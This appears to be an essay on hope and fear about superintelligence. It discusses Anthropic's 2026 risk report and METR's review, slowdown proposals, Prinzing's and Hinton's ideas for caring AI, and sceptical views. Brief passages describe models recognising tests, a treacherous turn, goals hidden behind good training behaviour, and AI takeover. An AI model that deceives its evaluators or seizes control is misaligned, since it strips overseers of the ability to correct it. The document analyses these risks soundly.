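Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models the company had up to July, rates the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. The previous rating was "very low", as the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) points out. The report argues that the models probably can't do much in secret, that their known faults would do little harm, and that a model is very unlikely to be severely misaligned throughout without anyone noticing. Anthropic also lists ways it could be wrong. For example, models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which a treacherous turn would require.

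In METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication but removed nothing from it.

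If today's models are safe mainly because they are weak, their safety record is poor evidence about much stronger systems, since each improvement removes some of that protection. Later models will not necessarily be dangerous, because alignment methods may improve as well.

### Calls to slow down

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government for tools to slow AI down if that became necessary, but did not ask it to slow AI down immediately (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*).

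Amodei supported a slowdown in September, citing the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing part in building its successors. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers would have learned almost nothing useful from the weak models of the time. Now, he argues, an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In terms of Bostrom's model of delay, he is saying that safety work has become productive enough to justify waiting.

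His plan has three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with employee-like access, which Anthropic has begun to do. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, to the extent that anyone can verify compliance.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation in November. Companies would have to assess their risks and accept outside testing and evaluators, and the government could block risky training. To slow AI's role in building AI, a company that made a much stronger model would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. *AI: Pacing 2.0* (Parekh, 2026) says that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version of this rule to itself.

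Such a wait would put a minimum on what Ord calls the generation time. A company could then complete at most four to six rounds a year, and by Ord's theorem its AI could not improve without limit in a finite time. But the rule would limit only the number of rounds. If each round doubled some measure of ability, six rounds would multiply that measure by 64 within a year. A company might also avoid the wait by making many improvements, each too small to count as a much stronger model.

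David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, is a prominent opponent. In September he asked why AI companies need the government's permission to slow down, according to Bolt's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). A company can slow down alone, but its rivals may then overtake it. Amodei says that some agreements between companies would be legally difficult without government support.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. The charge has some support. A large company can afford audits that might ruin a small one. Mowshowitz says in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that an earlier draft bill leaked from Anthropic would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than no bill. But a compulsory wait after each much stronger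 model would restrict the leading companies most, including Anthropic.

Wimbish and Dayen (2026), in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, suggest that AI companies may want a slowdown because they are spending money so fast. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a race driven by profit is dangerous, but doesn't want the companies running it to write the rules. Some researchers doubt there is anything to slow down. The computer scientist Mark Riedl, quoted by Scientific American, accused the big companies of joining a "hype train" about recursive self-improvement.

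These suspicions are a good reason for people outside the companies to check the evidence and write the rules. They don't show that the danger is imaginary, because a company can profit from a warning that is also true.

Critics who are more afraid than Amodei think he asks for too little. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence and monitor anyone who owns more than a handful of advanced chips. Amodei considers a halt neither possible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first and people would lose its benefits. But if Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it makes no difference who builds superintelligence first, and a 90-day wait between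 models would only postpone the same result.

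## Which attitude the arguments support

A person can reasonably feel both hope and fear about superintelligence unless they are certain how it will turn out. Someone who thinks there is a 40 percent chance that it will arrive and go well, and a 10 percent chance that it will arrive and go badly, has reason for both. A patient waiting for test results can likewise hope for good news and fear bad news. Dario Amodei has written one long essay about how AI could cure most diseases and another about its dangers without contradicting himself.

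"Love" and "fear" each cover several attitudes. People can be fond of a tool, hope for an outcome, trust an agent, or love a being with interests of its own. Each of these attitudes makes sense under different conditions and has a corresponding fear. Good seems to have had more than one of them in mind when he wrote that the machines would be "feared and respected, and perhaps even loved".

| Attitude | Makes sense if | Matching fear | Makes sense if |
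|---|---|---|---|
| Fondness for a tool | It works and does little harm | Fear of accidents and misuse | It can fail badly, or people can hurt others with it |
| Hope for an outcome | The outcome is good and possible | Fear of an outcome | The outcome is bad and possible |
| Trust in an agent | It is competent and would treat you well even if it didn't have to | Distrust of an agent | It has power over you, and its goals are bad or unknown |
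| Love for a being | Things can go well or badly for it | Fear for a being | Somebody could harm it |

Fondness is the easiest attitude to justify. Bishop is fond of robots that mow lawns, even though he thinks the singularity will never happen. Hope also needs little justification, since people can reasonably hope for unlikely things.

Trust is much harder to justify, because it requires a reason to think an agent would behave well when it could get away with behaving badly. METR thinks Anthropic's models are probably safe mainly because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, which is not a reason to trust them.

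There can be reason to distrust an AI even if it means no harm. In *You are no longer the smartest type of thing on Earth* (2026), the economics writer Noah Smith says his pet rabbit bit him while trying to move a towel, and remarks that he would be dead if the rabbit had been a tiger.

The case for loving AI depends on whether machines can have experiences, which made no difference to Good's argument. If Bishop is right that running a program never produces consciousness, a superintelligence would probably have no welfare for people to care about. If he is wrong, people might have reason to care about machines even when they are right to distrust them.

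### Prinzing's loving machine

Human safety depends less on whether people love the machines than on whether the machines care about people. In *Friendly superintelligent AI*, the philosopher Michael Prinzing proposes giving a machine the goal of loving humanity. He starts from the problem that a machine can follow almost any direct instruction in a terrible way. A machine told to maximise human happiness, for example, might put electrodes in everyone's brain and keep them in a permanent stupor.

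He would start with a machine of roughly human intelligence that was likely to improve itself. As it became more intelligent, it would understand love better, and because its goal was to love people, it would act on that understanding.

Psychologists distinguish several kinds of love, and Prinzing means the kinds people feel for close friends and for someone in need. He cites a study by Hegi and Bergner in which people treated caring about the other person's well-being for that person's own sake as essential to love. They found it contradictory to call a relationship love if it lacked this.

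This kind of love is different from obedience. If Abe loves Bea and she wants a house by the sea, he will help her get one unless he thinks it would be bad for her. Prinzing considers the objection that a machine that loved the leader of al-Qaeda would help him destroy his enemies. He answers that the machine should love everyone equally, and when two friends you love are fighting, you don't help one ruin the other.

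Love also rules out some actions that a simple instruction to promote well-being would allow. If a surgeon killed a healthy man to save five other people with his organs, total well-being might increase, but it would be hard to say that the surgeon loved him.

Prinzing compares his idea with two others. Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that a superintelligence should do what people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wished to be. Prinzing objects that working this out for eight billion people would take an astronomical amount of computing, and that neo-Nazis and their opponents might agree on very little even when idealised. He adds that the machine would have no examples of idealised people to learn from, though it would have plenty of examples of love. Bostrom's alternative is for the machine to discover what is morally right and do it. Prinzing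 replies that it would have to learn about morality from people, who disagree about almost every part of it.

Prinzing's point about examples also counts against his own proposal. Nobody has ever loved eight billion people equally, so the love a machine could study is partial, like that of a parent who rescues their own child first. The machine would also have to decide who counts as a person, and Prinzing is unsure whether to include fetuses and animals.

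A loving machine could also be wrong about what is good for people. Prinzing gives the example of a religious zealot who forces others to convert and sincerely believes this helps them. He expects a superintelligence to have better-informed views, and to leave people free to run their own lives because freedom is part of their well-being. He may be right, but people would have to trust the machine's judgement before they could check it.

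Prinzing gives engineers a good aim, but he deliberately sets aside the main difficulty, which is how to get a concept like love into a machine. Today's language models can discuss love in detail, so the concept itself may no longer be the hard part. But a model can understand love without having it as a goal, and, as Yudkowsky and Soares point out, good behaviour in training is consistent with many different goals.

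### Hinton's maternal instincts

At the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, Geoffrey Hinton similarly suggested that AI should have "maternal instincts" and that people should be like its baby, as Rogelberg (2025) reported in *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models*. On CNN, in a remark quoted by illuminem, he said, "if it's not going to parent me, it's going to replace me." He argued that people could not keep more intelligent machines subservient forever, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton urges researchers to design AI with nurturing instincts*. The only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one is a baby controlling its mother.

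Hinton is probably right that people couldn't control a superintelligence by force. But a baby has very limited control over its mother. It can get her to feed it at night, but it has no say in where the family lives. An AI with maternal instincts might keep people safe and comfortable while making every important decision for them. And unlike babies, who grow up, people might never catch up with the machine.

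Maternal care evolved because mothers who looked after their young left more descendants. AI has no such history, so engineers would have to produce the instinct through training, which raises Prinzing's difficulty again. Even the evolved instinct is easy to fool, as when a reed warbler feeds a cuckoo chick several times its own size. A machine with an equally crude instinct might care for something that only resembled a person.

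A 2015 NPR commentary on the website of the Boston broadcaster GBH objects to giving machines our values. Its author argues that a machine without values is an appliance that people only need to make safe, while a machine with values is a person, and imposing ours on it would be like slavery. In the author's view, people would instead have to persuade such machines that human beings matter.

The objection leaves out a third possibility, that a machine might pursue goals without having any interests that people could violate, as a chess program does. And even if a machine is a person, its makers can't avoid influencing what it values, any more than parents can. But the objection is right that people might exploit a machine that loves them. If the machine has interests of its own, a decent relationship would require people to care about those interests too.

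### The nerd apocalypse

Some critics think that both hope and fear about the singularity are religious. In a 2016 talk, *Superintelligence: The Idea That Eats Smart People*, the programmer Maciej Cegłowski called belief in it "Religion 2.0". In his description, the machine is all-powerful and all-knowing, and it is either a kind God or the Devil, depending on how carefully the programmers worked. It promises eternal life, and the believers say that everyone must act now and that they need money.

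Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine visitors in strange robes who say that a UFO is coming. Their arguments seem irrefutable, but a sensible person would also take the robes into account. He thinks people should likewise judge AI risk by how the belief affects those who hold it. Among believers, he finds grandiosity, contempt for ordinary politics, and rich men who see themselves as Batman.

This is a reason to examine the arguments carefully, but it can't show that they are wrong. In Cegłowski's own opening example, physicists wondered before the first atomic bomb test in 1945 whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire. That fear was as apocalyptic as any religious one, and they dealt with it by doing the calculation. Cegłowski points out that they understood nuclear reactions well, while nobody understands minds in the same way. That makes the danger from AI harder to rule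 out. He also said in 2016 that the subject couldn't be studied by experiment, but researchers can now run experiments on AI's contribution to AI research.

He is more convincing when he says that the singularity distracts people. He compares those who worry about it to atomic scientists who thought only about the risk of igniting the atmosphere and forgot that they were building nuclear weapons. His own worries are surveillance and the power that AI gives some people over others.

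Robbins (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, compares today's fears of AI with those of medieval England. In 1009 King Æthelred answered a Viking invasion with three days of national prayer, and in 1014 the Archbishop of York preached that the world was "nearing the end". The world did not end, but the Vikings were a real danger and had driven Æthelred into exile by the time of the sermon. People can describe a real danger in religious terms, and those terms may lead them to a useless response.

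Apocalyptic language can also serve political ends. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, O'Sullivan (2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can make it safe. In *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, Sinha (2026) thinks panic and utopian hype both depend on "broken metaphors" that distort policy. Sinha was writing just after President Trump told the United Nations that he wanted to rename frontier AI "super intelligence", and that whoever won it would win.

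### AI as normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer an alternative to both hope and fear in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They object that utopians and pessimists both treat AI as something like a separate species. They instead compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world but remained tools. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they stress that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

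Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, expects AI's effects to take decades. He advises governments to "improve resilience, promote diffusion", that is, to strengthen society's defences and help people use AI. If he is right, fondness and caution are the appropriate attitudes to AI, which is not something to trust or love.

The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this view's claims that advanced AI would spread slowly, that AI progress has strict speed limits, and that people could control AI safely without aligning it. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, adds that a technology whose effects arrive gradually at first may still turn out to be unlike any earlier one.

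Narayanan (2026) accepts part of this in *What will be left for us to work on?*, where he says that his framework is correct "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example through recursive self-improvement. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Because his framework describes a world without a singularity, it can't be evidence that there won't be one.

### Whether the explosion matters

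Thorstad, who doubts the singularity, says the idea helped shift charitable giving from global health and development towards preventing catastrophes such as a takeover by self-improving AI. He concludes that if an intelligence explosion is very unlikely, much of the reason for that shift disappears. Some proposals also become less urgent, such as "windfall clauses", which would commit AI companies to share extreme profits.

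People can fear AI without expecting an explosion, but Thorstad thinks they then have more to prove. If progress is slower, rival systems and human institutions have more time to stop any one machine from taking over. If the machines are less powerful, it is harder to explain how they could destroy humanity. Even a deliberate attempt using every nuclear weapon would probably fail. If the danger is distant, it may be better to leave the problem to later generations, who will know more and probably be richer. Safety research on today's systems might not apply to theirs, just as research on the rule-based programs of earlier decades doesn't apply to ours.

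The last point has become weaker, because today's kind of system is already speeding up AI research. The other two are still good objections to the argument that AI will kill everyone simply because it is becoming very capable.

Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, says that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether an explosion is near. He thinks this is the wrong question because AI is becoming superhuman anyway, so its dangers and benefits don't depend on an explosion. In another 2026 post on his blog, Noahpinion, he wrote that superintelligence, or whatever one wants to call it, is "certainly here", but the world "remains much the same".

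Smith is right that steady progress could produce very dangerous machines, as in Sandberg's linear takeover. But an explosion would still matter a great deal, because it would leave much less time to correct mistakes. Smith's observation that the world has hardly changed also gives Narayanan some support, since it suggests that even very capable AI takes time to have large effects.

### At 5 percent and at 50

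Suppose one person gives the singularity a 5 percent chance and another gives it 50. Both think if it comes, there is a one in five chance it will kill everyone.

| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| No singularity | 95% | 50% |
| Singularity that goes well | 4% | 40% |
| Singularity that kills everyone | 1% | 10% |

The second person has more reason for both hope and fear, but the first still can't ignore the danger, because even a 1 percent chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths.

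People who disagree about how likely a singularity is can still agree on many policies. Outside auditors, better defences against cyberattacks and honest reporting by AI companies are useful with or without a singularity. They may disagree about slowing AI down. Suppose a year's delay would lower the risk of extinction from a singularity by one percentage point. On Bostrom's figures, if a singularity is coming, the delay would save 82 million expected lives and lose up to 62 million, a net gain of at least 20 million. Multiplied by the chance that a singularity is coming, that gain is at least 1 million lives at 5 percent and at least 10 million at 50 percent.

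If the delay had no other effects, both people should support it. But suppose it also delayed ordinary medical AI, and 3 million people died as a result, whether or not the singularity ever came. Then the first person should oppose the delay and the second should support it, even though they disagree only about how likely the singularity is.

Narayanan and Kapoor would object to the whole calculation. As Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises their view, an insurer can base its probabilities on records of past accidents, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the numbers are guesses, and a government should not base a policy on the difference between 5 and 6 percent. But a government still has to decide what to do about the risk without a reliable number, and if it does nothing, it is acting as if the risk were small.

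A probability close to zero is also hard to defend. Dan Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, is broadly sympathetic to the sceptics but knows of no conclusive argument for their view, so he thinks they must take seriously the chance that they are wrong. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and it achieved one in July 2025. At the other extreme, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Paul Christiano now thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months and wants a pause.

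These probabilities also affect private decisions. Narayanan says that people who expect AI to replace them within a few years may sensibly try to get rich first, but if AI instead makes people more capable, they will have wasted the best time in history to learn new skills. Learning those skills is clearly the better choice at a probability of 5 percent, and it still makes sense at 50 percent, combined with saving more money than usual.

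Some optimists consider having their brains frozen or scanned so that a superintelligence can revive them. Thorstad points out that both procedures are expensive and would kill anyone who underwent them while still alive. Even the second person thinks there is only a 40 percent chance of a singularity that goes well, and the company storing the brain would also have to stay in business until then.
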